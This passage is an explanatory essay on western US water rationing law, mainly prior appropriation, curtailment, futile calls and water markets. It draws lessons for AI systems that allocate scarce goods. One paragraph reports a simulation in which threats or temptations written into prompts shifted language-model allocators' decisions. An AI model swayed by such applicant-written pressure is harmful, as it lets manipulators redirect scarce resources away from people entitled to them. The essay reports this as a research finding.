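# Water Rationing Law and the Priorities of AI Systems That Allocate Scarce Resources

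## Allocators and the three aims they must balance

Water rationing law determines who goes short when a river cannot supply everyone with a right to draw on it. In the western United States, its core idea dates to the California Gold Rush of 1849, and state officials still apply it in droughts. Those officials are allocators. An allocator is a person, agency or computer system that decides who receives how much of a scarce good. Hospitals with too few ventilators and housing offices are also allocators, as is the software that either might use. Every allocator has an allocation objective, which consists of the quantity it tries to maximize or minimize and the constraints it must respect. A human official can leave this objective vague, but someone who builds an AI system for the same job usually has to write it down. Western water law contains more than 150 years of attempts to do that.

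### Three users and too little water

The Brazos River runs some 900 miles from northwest Texas to the Gulf Coast, supplying farmers, cities and industries. Texas Public Radio (2016) described Dow Chemical as by far its largest user and the holder of its oldest rights. During a severe drought in 2012, Dow made a call on its 1942 right. A call is a senior user's demand that juniors (the holders of newer rights) stop diverting water until the senior right is full. Iowa State University counted 845 permit holders who lost the use of their rights, 716 of them crop irrigators. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state agency in charge, cited public health, safety and welfare in letting cities and power plants keep pumping, although their rights were also junior. The Texas Farm Bureau sued.

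In a simplified version of this dispute, with invented figures, a river can supply 70 kaf (thousand acre-feet; an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, or 1,233 cubic metres). A chemical plant with the oldest right claims 50 kaf, a group of irrigators with a newer right claims 30, and a town with the newest right claims 20.

| Aim | Plant (claims 50) | Irrigators (claim 30) | Town (claims 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
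| Honour existing rights, oldest first | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Use the water where it does most good | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Share the loss equally | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Each row uses all the water. The second row assumes that an acre-foot does the most good in the town's taps, somewhat less in the plant and the least on the fields. Different assumptions would change that row. Better data on the river would not help anyone choose between the rows.

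TCEQ's order came close to the second row. In *Texas Commission on Environmental Quality v. Texas Farm Bureau* (2015), the Texas Court of Appeals held that the agency had no power to issue it. The Texas Water Code ranks water rights by date and also lists preferred uses, with homes and cities at the top and recreation near the bottom. TCEQ argued that it had to balance the two, and warned that strict date order could cut off a small community hospital before a recreational fishing pond. The judges held that the preferences could operate only within the date ranking, because the legislature had told the agency to act "in accordance with" date order but to follow the preferred uses only as far as practicable. They added that they could not depart from the text just because the policy might seem unwise.

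In *Authority to Protect Public Health, Safety, and Welfare During Droughts* (2021), TCEQ reported that no call since the ruling had forced it to cut off a city or a power plant, though a future call might. A city that was cut off could apply for an emergency transfer of someone else's water right, paying fair market value plus damages.

### What each aim means, and who defends it

For an allocator, efficiency is the total benefit that recipients draw from the good. Economists also use the word more loosely, for any division in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The economist Hervé Moulin points out in *Fair Distribution* that when people split a single divisible good of which everyone wants more, every division meets that looser test. All three rows of the table meet it, so only the stricter sense is useful here.

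Moulin illustrates the case for efficiency with an old story about children who all want the same flute. Everyone within earshot enjoys the music, so the flute should go to the best player. But benefit is hard to measure. An auction identifies the highest bidder, and Moulin notes that this is the person who benefits most only if the bidders are about equally rich. "Most good" also has more than one meaning. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, separates giving to those who will end up best off from giving to those who will gain most. Some elite schools do the first when they admit pupils who are already gifted, and battlefield medics do the second when they pass over both the lightly wounded and the hopeless.

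Equity is fairness in how recipients fare against one another, and it has at least three versions that disagree:

- By need, people who require more to reach the same level receive more. Moulin's example is food: a pregnant woman has to eat more than an elderly man to be equally well nourished.
- By equal shares, everyone receives the same amount up to the size of the claim. In the example the plant and the irrigators get 25 each and the town gets its full 20.
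- By equal loss, everyone gives up the same amount, which produces the 40, 20 and 10 in the table.

Equal shares favor small claimants, while large claimants do better under equal loss, where everyone's claim is cut by the same amount. Pro rata division, in proportion to the size of each claim, gives a result between the two, at 35, 21 and 14. Need is harder to compute, because a claim shows only what someone asked for, and a plant's operator may ask for much more water than the plant needs. People who defend allocation by need point to thirst and illness. Supporters of equal shares argue that some entitlements, such as the vote, don't depend on how well people use them. The argument for equal loss is that nobody is to blame for a drought, so everyone should lose the same amount.

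A settled claim is an entitlement that its holder already has and relies on, such as an old water right or years on a waiting list. Defenders of such claims say that a farmer who planted an orchard in reliance on a water right would never have done so if the state could have given the water to a better use in the first dry year. Moulin gives two grounds for settled claims. He lists seniority among rights that hold regardless of need, merit or use, as when a child's father owns the flute and has no interest in playing it. But he treats time on an organ waiting list as something that earns a reward. A claim can have the first ground without the second, since a company that bought a nineteenth-century water right last year has the right's seniority but did none of the waiting.

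The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen told the flute story with three children. In The Independent's summary, the egalitarian gives the flute to Bob, who is poorest; the libertarian gives it to Carla, who is entitled to what she made; and the utilitarian gives it to Anne, who can play it. According to The New Republic's *The Ideal and the Real*, Sen held that each claim can withstand impartial scrutiny. If he is right, argument alone will not bring the Brazos farmers and the cities to agree, and somebody with authority has to choose.

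### What an AI allocator is

There are several kinds of AI allocators, and real systems often combine them. A prediction model estimates what would happen to each person with and without the resource. A scoring system turns facts about a person into one number, and the agency serves people from the top of the list. An optimizer compares complete sets of assignments and picks the one that does best on its objective without breaking a constraint. A language-model agent reads a description of the situation and names the recipients, sometimes with no objective beyond what is in its instructions.

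GeoMatch, from Stanford's Immigration Policy Lab, combines prediction with optimization. In a Swiss trial described by Stanford HAI, it recommends a canton for each asylum seeker to maximize employment prospects after three years, within each canton's fixed share of arrivals. Placement officers decide how to use the recommendations. *Google and Rockefeller Helped Fund the Stanford AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the tool has also recommended US locations for refugees, with officers again making the final decision. South Africa has handed over more of the decision to an automated system, which since 2020 has vetted who qualifies for the Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court found that system unconstitutional, and Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the government has appealed.

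Language-model allocators have so far been tested mainly in simulation. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. After each round the allocator saw the group's return on cost and a measure of inequality. The researchers concluded that most models lean utilitarian, raising output but causing severe inequality. Their figures suggest that most of the models gave up equality for rather little output. The best language model scored 69 for efficiency, while a simple rule of choosing among the best performers so far scored 122. On the combined score for efficiency and equality, 15 of the 20 did worse than an allocator that picked recipients at random. The models date from 2025 and the recipients were programs, so these results are weak evidence about current systems and real people.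 The researchers also found that threats or temptations in the prompt pushed the models towards more equal divisions. That finding may hold for longer, and it is a problem for any allocator that applicants can write to.

### How an objective leaves someone with nothing

Nobody has to intend that a user go without. In the row that puts water where it does most good, the irrigators get zero, and they would get zero whether an acre-foot on their fields were worth half as much as one in the plant or 99 percent as much. So long as each extra acre-foot is worth the same as the last, an allocator that maximizes the total fills the best use completely before it gives the next one anything, and the size of the gap between them makes no difference. (Crops whose first watering is worth far more than their last would fare better.)

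Constraints then change who bears the loss. If every user is guaranteed at least 10 kaf, the irrigators receive 10, the town keeps its 20, and the plant drops to 40 to supply the guarantee. If date order is the constraint, as the Texas court held, the first row follows whatever the objective is. TCEQ had weighed date order against other considerations, but once the judges made it a constraint, the agency's other aims could no longer affect who was cut.

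Many goods come in whole units, one to a person, so giving someone less means giving them a lower chance of getting one. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, worked out the arithmetic for public agencies. An agency might have 150 places for 300 applicants, ranked in three groups of 100. Under strict ranking, everyone in the first group gets a place, those in the second have a 50 percent chance, and those in the third have none. If the agency instead reserves 50, 30 and 20 percent of the places for the three groups, the chances become 75, 45 and 30 percent. Every group then has some chance, but 25 people in the top group miss out on places they would have had under strict ranking.

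Under strict ranking, new arrivals in a high group reduce the chances of people below them, while arrivals at the bottom do not affect those above. Junior water users face the same asymmetry. Moon and Guha show that as places run short, the ratio between two populations' chances can grow without limit even while the gap in percentage points stays small. Replacing the ranking with a rule that maximizes total benefit does not solve this. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (2026) cites evidence that allocators that maximize total benefit without a fairness constraint tend to amplify existing inequities.

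### Who owns a river, and who may use it

The State Water Resources Control Board, California's water regulator, explains in *Water Rights 101* (2024) that all water belongs to the people of the state. A farm or a city holds only a right to use some of it. That right is property, but the use must be reasonable and beneficial.

There are two basic kinds of water right. A riparian right comes with owning land on the bank. California adopted the idea from English common law in 1850. As the board explains in *The Water Rights Process*, the holder needs no permit but may take only the natural flow and may not store it for the dry season. Riparian users share a shortage among themselves. An appropriative right comes from taking water and putting it to use, on the bank or miles away. Gold miners developed this kind because they did not own the land they worked and so had no riparian rights (Library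 of Congress, 2014). Each appropriative right has a date, and in a shortage the holders of the newest rights must stop taking water first, a rule known as prior appropriation. Colorado and eight other states apply it strictly, according to InTeGrate's *Doctrine of Prior Appropriation*, while California, Texas and several others combine the two kinds of right. In California, riparian users generally have priority over appropriators.

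State agencies issue permits, keep the records and order curtailment, which means reducing or stopping diversions when there is too little water to satisfy all rights. Courts decide who holds which rights on a disputed river, and they can strike down an agency's rules, as in Texas. The federal government usually leaves allocation to the states, but it holds water rights of its own. Brougher (2011), in *Indian Reserved Water Rights Under the Winters Doctrine*, notes that these often matter on federal land, including Indian reservations. The federal Bureau of Reclamation also built most of the large federal supply projects in the West, including Hoover Dam. The extent of federal authority beyond this is disputed. Getches (2008), in *The Situation in the United States of America*, observes that the Supreme Court generally upholds federal regulatory laws affecting water, while WSWC (2026), the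 western states' joint council on water policy, urged Congress to ensure that its legislation does not interfere with state water law.

### Why study water law

The conflict is old. California's legislature gave appropriative rights the force of law in 1851, so several generations have had time to find faults in the rules. The rules are also explicit, since a right has a holder, a source, an amount, a place of use and usually a date, which is close to the form a programmer would want. People who lose can sue, and judges then have to give reasons. In *Managing Water Scarcity*, a study of curtailment in California, Green Nylen, Owen and Harder (2023) write that litigation inevitably follows when the state board uses its powers in untested ways.

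The outcomes of water rationing can also be measured. In August 2022 about 80 users on the Shasta River in northern California defied a curtailment order, and the recorded flow fell by more than half for about a week. Few allocators of housing or medical care can see a breach of their rules so quickly. The same study found that the board had never carried out curtailments in a simple and predictable way, so the record includes many failures, which are at least as useful to a designer as successes.

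Whether any of this holds for other goods should be tested case by case. Das, drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, warns that the ethics of allocation in one setting may not carry over to another. The comparison could fail for goods that can't be divided. An allocator can cut an irrigator's water by 30 percent but can't give a patient 70 percent of a kidney. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* addresses this problem by aiming for fair shares on average over many rounds. That suits a food bank that distributes every day, but it does much less for a person who gets only one chance.

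## Ranking users by date: how prior appropriation works

### From the mining camps to the courts

The gold miners who came to California in 1849 dug on federal land without permission. Before 1851 no state or federal law protected their finds, so they made their own rules. The miners of a district met, agreed how to mark and record claims, and gave the better right to whoever had arrived first. They ranked claims to water in the same way, because a miner needed running water to wash gold out of gravel, and anyone who diverted the stream higher up could stop the work below.

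Arriving first was not enough to keep a claim. McCurdy's *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California, 1850-1866* describes early prospectors who tried to hold huge tracts and rent them out. The camps responded by capping the size of a claim and the number of claims one person could work. A miner who stayed away too long, or did not work the claim diligently, lost it. The camps had similar rules for water. When later arrivals outnumbered the first, they sometimes called a meeting and voted to shrink everyone's claim. California's Supreme Court generally allowed this where the first few miners had given themselves outsized claims, but it would not let a new majority take away rights acquired under customary limits.

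The same court applied the miners' rule to water in *Irwin v. Phillips* (1855). A canal owner had diverted a stream to supply mines elsewhere. Other miners later took up claims along its banks and demanded the water back, relying on the common-law principle that a stream must flow in its natural channel. The judges held that this principle protects people who own land on the bank, and neither side owned any. The state had encouraged both mining and canal building, so the two rights stood "upon an equal footing", and the judges broke the tie by asking which came first.

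Colorado's settlers applied the same rule to farming. According to the Colorado State Archives, the first irrigation law there, of 1859–60, drew on the codes of the miners' courts. In 1879, St. Vrain Creek ran too low to supply both the farms along it and the Left Hand Ditch, which took water over a divide into the next valley. The farmers tore out part of the ditch company's dam, and the company sued. In *Coffin v. Left Hand Ditch Co.* (1882), the Colorado Supreme Court sided with the company, although the farmers owned the banks. It held that riparian rights did not suit such a dry place. The court reasoned that people had built houses and cultivated thousands of acres "with the understanding that appropriations of water would be protected", and that denying priority would destroy much of what they had built. It also held that priority did not depend on where the water was used, because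 otherwise someone could settle on the creek in 1875 and ruin farms across the divide that had used its water for ten years.

The court could have ruled differently, because an 1861 statute told commissioners to divide a scarce stream "in a just and equitable proportion", with due regard to everyone's legal rights, which reads like an instruction to share. The judges took "legal rights" to mean rights ranked by date, so the commissioners had to supply earlier users first until the water ran out. The farmers also alleged that the ditch's builders had promised to stop diverting whenever the creek held only enough for the settlers on it. The judges replied that even if the builders had promised this, the company deserved notice before anyone broke its dam.

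The western states at first left disputes over these rights to the courts. Beginning with Wyoming in 1889, most of these states moved control to state officials (Morriss, 2001, *Lessons from the Development of Western Water Law for Emerging Water Markets*).

### What a right contains

A person traditionally acquired an appropriative right by diverting unappropriated water from a natural stream and putting it to a beneficial use, one the law accepts as worthwhile, such as irrigation, mining or household supply. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schodde v. Twin Falls Land and Water Company* (1912), the company's lawyers added that the person must intend such a use from the start and begin it within a reasonable time.

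These requirements were meant to keep out speculators. Abrams (2019), in *Prior Appropriation and the Commons*, points out that when people dug canals with shovels, few could divert more than they needed, and later arrivals could tell from a visible ditch how much water was left. The beneficial-use test stopped anyone from taking water just to hold it for resale. Big projects take years to build, so states such as Colorado grant a conditional right that keeps its early date as long as the holder can show steady progress.

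Under the diversion test, a ditch was good evidence that someone was serious about using water, but a person who wanted to leave water in the river for fish had no ditch to show. In 1974 the Idaho Supreme Court voted three to two to let the state's parks department claim the flow through Malad Canyon without diverting it. Two of the three judges in the majority added that this use would count as beneficial only until more urgent needs made it unreasonable.

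A finished right specifies a date, an amount, a place of use, a purpose and often a season. The amount is usually a rate of flow in cubic feet per second (cfs); one cfs for a day is about two acre-feet. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Cary v. Cochran* (1940) gives typical entries. The Central Power Company held 140 cfs from the Platte River for power, dated September 10, 1882, and irrigators on the same canal held 22 cfs with the same date for particular lands in Buffalo County. The company also held 485 cfs dated 1920. One user can therefore rank near the top for some of its water and far down for the rest. Purpose and season matter because other people plan around them. If a farm irrigates only in summer, someone else may come to depend on the river in winter.

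### Four rights on a falling river

Suppose four users share a river. The figures are invented and are in cubic feet per second (cfs). For now, assume that the users consume all the water they divert and that the river loses none along the way.

| Right | Claim | River at 100 | River at 70 | River at 40 | River at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranch, 1872 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Irrigation district, 1890 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
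| Factory, 1925 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Town, 1960 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 100 cfs everyone has enough and nobody makes a call, which the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024) describes as a "free river". When the flow drops to 70, the factory runs short and calls. The state shuts off the town, the only user with a later date, but the factory is still 5 cfs short. At 40 the district calls, and the factory has to stop taking water too. At 10 the ranch calls, everyone else is shut off, and the ranch gets half its right. In a shortage, at most one user receives part of a claim, while users with earlier dates receive their full claims and users with later dates receive nothing.

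Position on the river does not affect the order, so a senior user at the bottom can shut off a junior user 200 miles upstream. The Nebraska judges observed that dates on the Platte had no relation to location, which meant officials working back from the newest right had to close headgates scattered along the whole river.

### The limits on seniority

Beneficial use limits how much a senior user can claim. In the *Schodde* case, a farmer named Schodde irrigated about 430 acres along the Snake River in Idaho with eleven water wheels turned by the current, some of them 34 feet high. In 1905 the Twin Falls company finished a dam nine miles downstream to supply some 300,000 acres. Water backed up behind the dam and stilled the current, so the wheels stopped. Schodde had the earlier right and claimed $56,650 in damages. The Supreme Court ruled that his right covered the water that went onto his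 fields but not the current. Otherwise one farm could have kept others from using the Snake River. The limit is meant to leave later users whatever a senior user does not put to use, but it was hard on Schodde, who said he could no longer lift any water.

A water right on paper may be larger than the amount its holder actually uses. As Abrams explains, early users often overstated what they took, since junior users still had enough water and had no reason to object. On many rivers, the recorded claims came to exceed the entire flow. When a holder wants to transfer an old right, Colorado's courts have been willing to go by the holder's actual use rather than the decree, whereas New Mexico's Supreme Court ruled in 1968 that the decree controls.

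The rule against waste applies to water that a senior takes but uses badly, for instance by running it through a leaking canal. It is meant to keep juniors from losing their supply to replace water that leaks away. According to a document from the Colorado Department of Natural Resources, the state engineer will not shut off a junior for the benefit of a wasteful diversion. But Abrams finds the rule weak. Courts generally judge waste by local custom and demand improvement only when almost all similar users already do better, so a leaking canal generally does not count as wasteful if every other canal in the valley leaks too.

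Forfeiture removes rights that nobody uses. Without it, a long-abandoned claim could be revived with its old priority, and no junior could invest safely. In Nebraska, the period is ten years of continuous non-use. Failing to make a call does not by itself forfeit a right. The Nebraska Supreme Court recorded in *In re 2007 Appropriations of Niobrara River Waters* that no owner of the Spencer power plant had made a call for more than 50 years before 2007. The right survived because the plant had kept using water, including its full amount in 2006. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, juniors could keep diverting if they paid the plant's owner a fee.

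Forfeiture also works against the rule on waste. Tarlock (2001), in *The Future of Prior Appropriation in the New West*, argues that seniors who fear losing whatever they don't use have a strong reason to take their full amount and little reason to pay for better canals.

A fourth limit, the no-injury rule, protects juniors when a senior sells its right, which ranking by date alone would not do. In the table, users consumed all the water they diverted, but irrigators rarely do. If half of the district's 40 cfs seeps back into the river, the factory can use it. If the district then sold its right to a distant city that took all 40 cfs, the factory would lose that water even though its own right had not changed. The rule allows the sale only on terms that protect the factory, such as limiting the city to the 20 cfs that the district consumed.

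The no-injury rule lets downstream users object when a sale would reduce their water, but it appears not to cover more efficient irrigation, though the loss may be just as large. Farmers in Wyoming replaced flood irrigation with sprinklers, which let less water run back into the river, and Montana, downstream, objected. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) held that the farmers were only recapturing water that was already theirs, since they diverted no more than before. It concluded that such improvements appear to fall outside the no-injury rule in both states, as SCOTUSblog reported.

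Finally, a call is futile if shutting off the juniors would not get water to the senior. Officials then let the juniors keep diverting, since cutting them off would benefit nobody. In the Nebraska case, the power company and the irrigators took their 162 cfs near Kearney, where the Platte is wide and shallow and runs over sand and gravel. Experts estimated that while the riverbed was wet, delivering 162 cfs to the canal took about 700 cfs upstream at North Platte. Once the bed had dried out, almost nothing got through without a flood. The judges held that officials could let the juniors have the water if no usable quantity would reach the senior. Otherwise, officials had to send it, however much the river lost on the way. The judges wrote that letting officials decide whether the loss was worth it would destroy the purpose of the doctrine.

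Someone therefore has to predict what the river will do. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Futile Calls* suggests that the watermaster, the local official who distributes the water, consider soil moisture, temperature, evaporation and the state of the channel. These predictions can be wrong. When floodwater from Wyoming crossed into Nebraska in the summer of 1937, officials misjudged how much was coming and how much the river would lose, and the Kearney canal received none of the water it was due.

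Exceptions also need their own rules. The Colorado Division of Water Resources' *Written Instruction 2015-03* (2015) covers the futile call alone in six pages and twelve numbered directions. Under one direction, the state counts water that reservoir owners store during a futile call against their regular right. Otherwise, they could fill up during the futile call and save their regular right for later in the season, when using it would hurt other people.

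### When drinking water comes first

Most people would put a town's drinking water ahead of a factory, and several states have written such preferences into law. Colorado's constitution of 1876 gives the better right to the earlier user "as between those using the water for the same purpose", but it ranks domestic use above all other uses and farming above manufacturing. Taken literally, these rules rank users by purpose first and by date only within each purpose. Date then has close to the tie-breaking role it had in *Irwin v. Phillips*. With the river at 70 cfs, the town would get its full 25, the ranch 20, the district 25 and the factory nothing.

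But people had already spent money relying on their priority dates before such preferences existed. The Central Power Company had spent at least $225,000 on its plant and dam. Nebraska distinguished irrigation from power in its irrigation laws, the first of which dates from 1889, and in its 1920 constitution, but the company's oldest right dated from 1882, when the law treated the two alike. The judges held that later laws could not take that right away, and warned that a contrary ruling would raise problems under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take property without due process.

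A common compromise lets the preferred user take a senior user's water, but only for payment. Colorado's courts came to read the preference in their state's constitution this way, and Texas's emergency transfers to cities work similarly. The town pays the senior user for the value of the early date, so the cost falls on the townspeople who benefit. Without payment, the whole loss would fall on whichever farmer happened to hold the water they needed.

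Tarlock doubts that officials would ever enforce strict date order against a large city, and argues that law and money give cities a "super-preference." The law lets cities hold water for future growth, which a farmer could not do. Tarlock expects date order to serve increasingly as a measure of what a holder should receive when water is transferred.

### What "oldest first" leaves out

An allocator told only "oldest first" would give the ranch the whole river, because the instruction contains no quantities. Adding the recorded claims fixes that error but leaves others. In each row of the next table, the river carries 70 cfs and the four dates are unchanged.

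| What else is true | Ranch | District | Factory | Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| The ranch has only ever used 12 | 12 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| The ranch has forfeited its right | 0 | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| The ranch is downstream and no water would reach it | 0 | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| The ranch is downstream and 16 would reach it | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The town pays the district for 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

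An allocator that used only dates and claims would produce the first row every time. It would be wrong in the other five cases, and in four of them the town would go without water that the law allows it. In the fifth row, which uses the Platte's rate of loss on a wet bed, three users shut down completely and 54 cfs are lost so that 16 cfs can arrive. The Nebraska rule requires this result, though many people would call it a bad one. A designer who made the allocator weigh the loss against the delivery would be adding a condition that the judges considered and rejected.

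The rule alone would also let the district sell all 40 cfs to the distant city, because a list of dates and claims does not record the water that flows back to the stream after use.

Some of the missing conditions are much easier to write down than others. Forfeiture needs little more than a record of use and a count of years. A futile call requires a forecast and a decision about how little water is too little to be usable. Waste is harder still to define, because the standard depends on what the neighbours do and changes as they improve. A designer must also expect people to adapt to each condition, as seniors have done by using water only to keep their rights.

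Training a system on records of who received water would not solve the problem, because many seniors don't insist on their rank. In 1998 Oregon's watermasters took 7,663 regulatory actions on 265 streams but sent only six notices of violation. The state's water department, which Tarlock quotes, attributed the small number of notices to the watermasters' negotiations with users, and reported that seniors often volunteered to take less so that juniors would not lose everything. A system trained on those deliveries could mistake voluntary cuts for obligations, and might then impose them on seniors who had never agreed to take less.

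## What ranking by date does for efficiency and fairness

Senior water users in Oregon often gave up water they could have insisted on, so the case for ranking users by date cannot depend on everyone taking what the ranking allows. Its defenders argue instead that people are more willing to build when their place in line is secure, and that officials need to know little to apply the rule.

### The case for date order

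The best-documented argument for ranking by date is about investment. An irrigation canal costs a great deal before it delivers any water, and it can't be moved afterwards. By 1920, investors, most of them private, had put almost $700 million into western canals, dams and reservoirs (Leonard and Libecap 2016, *Collective Action by Contract*). Under riparian law, anyone who later acquired land on the riverbank could start taking water too, so the first builders could not know how much would be left for their canal.

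Leonard and Libecap model two farmers deciding whether to dig a ditch, alone or together. Any ditch has a fixed cost, so a farmer working alone can at best break even. If both are certain of getting the water, digging together leaves them a surplus of 1 in the model's units. If newcomers on the stream reduce the chance of delivery to 70 percent, the surplus falls just below zero and neither farmer digs. Even if the water is certain, the farmer nearer the river could take all of it once the ditch exists, and the other farmer would expect this and not contribute. If each farmer has a right to a stated quantity, a court can enforce it.

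The two economists tested the model on 7,800 Colorado water rights established between 1852 and 2013. They found that date order doubled investment in irrigation works and contributed between 3 and 21 percent of western states' income in 1930. The benefits were largest where settlers were strangers to one another. In small, older Hispanic communities with shared norms about irrigation, formal rights mattered far less. All these results compare date order with riparian rights, which set no quantities and admit newcomers. Fixed shares in the river, closed to later arrivals, would also have protected early builders, and the estimates do not show that ranking by date did better.

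Date order is also easy to apply, because the official does not have to decide whether an orchard matters more than a cannery. A priority date is a historical fact, so users cannot improve theirs by exaggerating a need or planting a crop that uses more water. Leonard and Libecap add that in a drought, officials need to monitor only the junior users ordered to stop, whereas under proportional cuts they must check everyone's diversions. Users also know their risk in advance, so a farmer whose 1925 right fails every third summer can plant hay instead of fruit trees.

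### First come, first served

The law allocates many things besides water in order of arrival, and Perry and Zarsky's *Queues in Law* gives several examples. The Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 required operators to send messages in the order received, except that government dispatches went first. The fund that compensated victims of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill processed claims in a single queue, but let people in financial need move to the front. Lenders with claims on the same collateral generally rank by date of filing unless one of them agrees to a lower rank. Water law has similar exceptions, such as preferences for household use. Perry and Zarsky argue that no single justification covers all these cases, so the rule's success with telegrams does little to justify using it for rivers.

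In *First Come, First Served?*, John and Millum (2020) argue that being first gives no one a moral claim. You feel wronged if a shopper with two items cuts in front of you at a checkout, but probably not if the same shopper uses the express lane, although in both cases someone who arrived after you is served before you. John and Millum conclude that cutting in is wrong because it takes advantage of people who are following the rules of a reasonably just queue. Without such rules, waiting gives people no claim, so if frightened people start queuing for a scarce flu drug before the government has decided how to distribute it, the government does not have to serve them first.

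John and Millum also consider John Locke's theory of property, which holds that whoever first works an unowned resource may come to own it. The theory seems to fit a miner digging a ditch, but Locke required that "enough, and as good" remain for others, and a scarce resource cannot meet that condition. On this view, a senior water user's claim comes from a system that people have accepted and planned around, and the strength of the claim depends on how just that system is.

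They do defend queues among people in similar circumstances, because if anyone might equally well have arrived first, a queue is about as fair as a lottery. Users of a western river are seldom that similar. In a queue at a counter, each customer also leaves after being served and everyone behind moves up, but on a river the senior irrigator is back at the front every summer. A town with a 1960 right moves up only if an older right lapses or the town buys one.

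### What the ranking costs in a dry year

Burness and Quirk (1979) made the standard economic objection to ranking by date in *Appropriative Water Rights and the Efficient Allocation of Resources*. In their model, identical firms draw from the same river, and each extra unit of water is worth less to a firm than the one before. Firms that share the water equally produce more in total than firms ranked by date, because the last unit a senior firm receives would have been worth more to a junior firm with less water.

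An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two farms can each use up to 100 units of water. An ordinary crop earns 10 times the square root of the water it receives, and a valuable crop earns 20 times the square root.

| River | Senior's crop | Junior's crop | Value if ranked | Value if shared equally | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary | Ordinary | 100 | 141 | 141 |
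| 100 | Valuable | Ordinary | 200 | 212 | 224 |
| 100 | Ordinary | Valuable | 100 | 212 | 224 |
| 180 | Valuable | Ordinary | 289 | 285 | 289 |

Ranking by date beats equal sharing only in the last row, where the shortage is mild and the senior user happens to have the better crop. It does worst in the third row, because seniority does not depend on the crop. Early settlers may have taken the best land, which would make ranking by date more efficient, but a ranking fixed in the nineteenth century cannot adjust to later changes in what people grow or where they live.

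Howe, Alexander and Moses (1982), in *The Performance of Appropriative Water Rights Systems in the Western United States*, frame the objection in terms of what an allocator maximizes. An allocator that maximizes total benefit can weight each user's benefit, for example to favor farming over recreation. Strict priority operates as if the junior user's benefit had zero weight until the senior user has a full supply, and a designer who copies the rule also copies that weighting.

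### How far trade repairs it

Defenders of date order reply that the ranking only decides who starts with the water. In the third row, the senior could sell 80 units to the junior. The senior's crop would lose 55 in value and the junior's would gain 179, so any total price between 55 and 179 would leave both better off. The economist Ronald Coase generalized this point in 1960, arguing that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, resources reach their best use no matter who holds the rights at first. *A Comparative Analysis of Water Allocation Institutions and Economic Efficiency* (Blumberg, 2024) notes that Burness and Quirk themselves acknowledged that efficient use under date order would require a competitive market in leases.

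Some users did trade during Colorado's drought of 1976–78. Howe and colleagues found that in the first year a surprising number of seniors shared their water for free. Groups of five or six arranged this among themselves, and state engineers sometimes negotiated agreements among 15 or 20. The free sharing tended to break down after the first year, while rentals, in which juniors paid seniors, generally lasted through the drought. People in ordinary queues seem less inclined to take payment. The field experiment in *A Market for Time* (2003) offered customers up to $10 to let a stranger cut in. Most agreed to wait longer, but only a small minority took the money. Goodwill may be enough for a few minutes in line or one dry summer, but not for several years of lost crops.

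Trade over longer distances is harder. *Transaction Costs and the Gains from Trade in Water Markets* (Hagerty, 2025) reports that in 2023 businesses in San Diego paid $2,855 an acre-foot for water, while farmers in the Imperial Valley, less than two hours' drive away, paid $20. *Water Rights and Markets in the U.S. Semiarid West* (Libecap, 2024) finds that western water markets have not developed enough to narrow such gaps.

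Hagerty estimated what a better water market would be worth in California, using records of sales between water districts, the local agencies that hold most of the state's water rights. When a district sells to two buyers at different prices in the same year, the difference shows how costly it is to deal with each. Changes in a district's prices from year to year show how much it values water as its supply rises and falls. In the median sale, costs including negotiation, regulatory review and delivery equaled 54 percent of the price.

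Hagerty then simulated trade among the 154 largest districts, with no costs except those of physically moving the water. Annual sales rose by 3 to 4 million acre-feet, from a starting level of 35,000 to 289,000 acre-feet. The gains from trade were $225 million to $644 million a year, and were largest in the dry year. This is consistent with *California's Water Market*, in which Hanak, Sencan and Ayres say that short-term sales soften droughts by moving water to where a shortage would cost most.

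These are large sums, but no more than 4 percent of what California spends on water supply. Water is expensive to move because it is heavy and some of it evaporates or seeps away in transit. If moving it were free, the gains would be two to three times as large, so much of the difference in price reflects geography and would remain after any legal reform. Only about half of the simulated districts appeared in the sales records, and Hagerty inferred the others' demand from their characteristics. The simulation also leaves out trade among farmers within a district. It starts from California's whole mixture of old rights and government supply contracts, so it does not isolate the cost of date order.

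Some of the reviews that make water trades expensive also protect people. California's regulators must make sure that a transfer does not injure other legal users, unreasonably affect fish and wildlife, or harm the economy of the county the water leaves. Hagerty observes that regulators try to prevent all harm rather than weigh it against the benefits. Estimates of what approval costs in the West, in fees, lawyers and consultants, range from 1 to 112 percent of the sale price. *Legal Change and Water Market Transaction Costs in Colorado* (Womble and Hanemann, 2020) gives the highest estimate and identifies legal conflict as a frequent cause. In Australia's Murray–Darling Basin, by contrast, online platforms can complete a deal and deliver the water within a day.

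Landowners control the Palo Verde Irrigation District in southern California, which transferred water to the Los Angeles area with little controversy. The neighboring Imperial Irrigation District, whose board answers to all local voters, spent years negotiating similar deals. Landowners collect the money from a sale, while other residents may lose work if farming shrinks. An economist who counts Imperial's long negotiations as a transaction cost is partly counting those residents' objections. Börk and Ziaja (2023) go further and dispute the claim that water markets maximize social welfare by maximizing efficiency.

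### Water that people use twice

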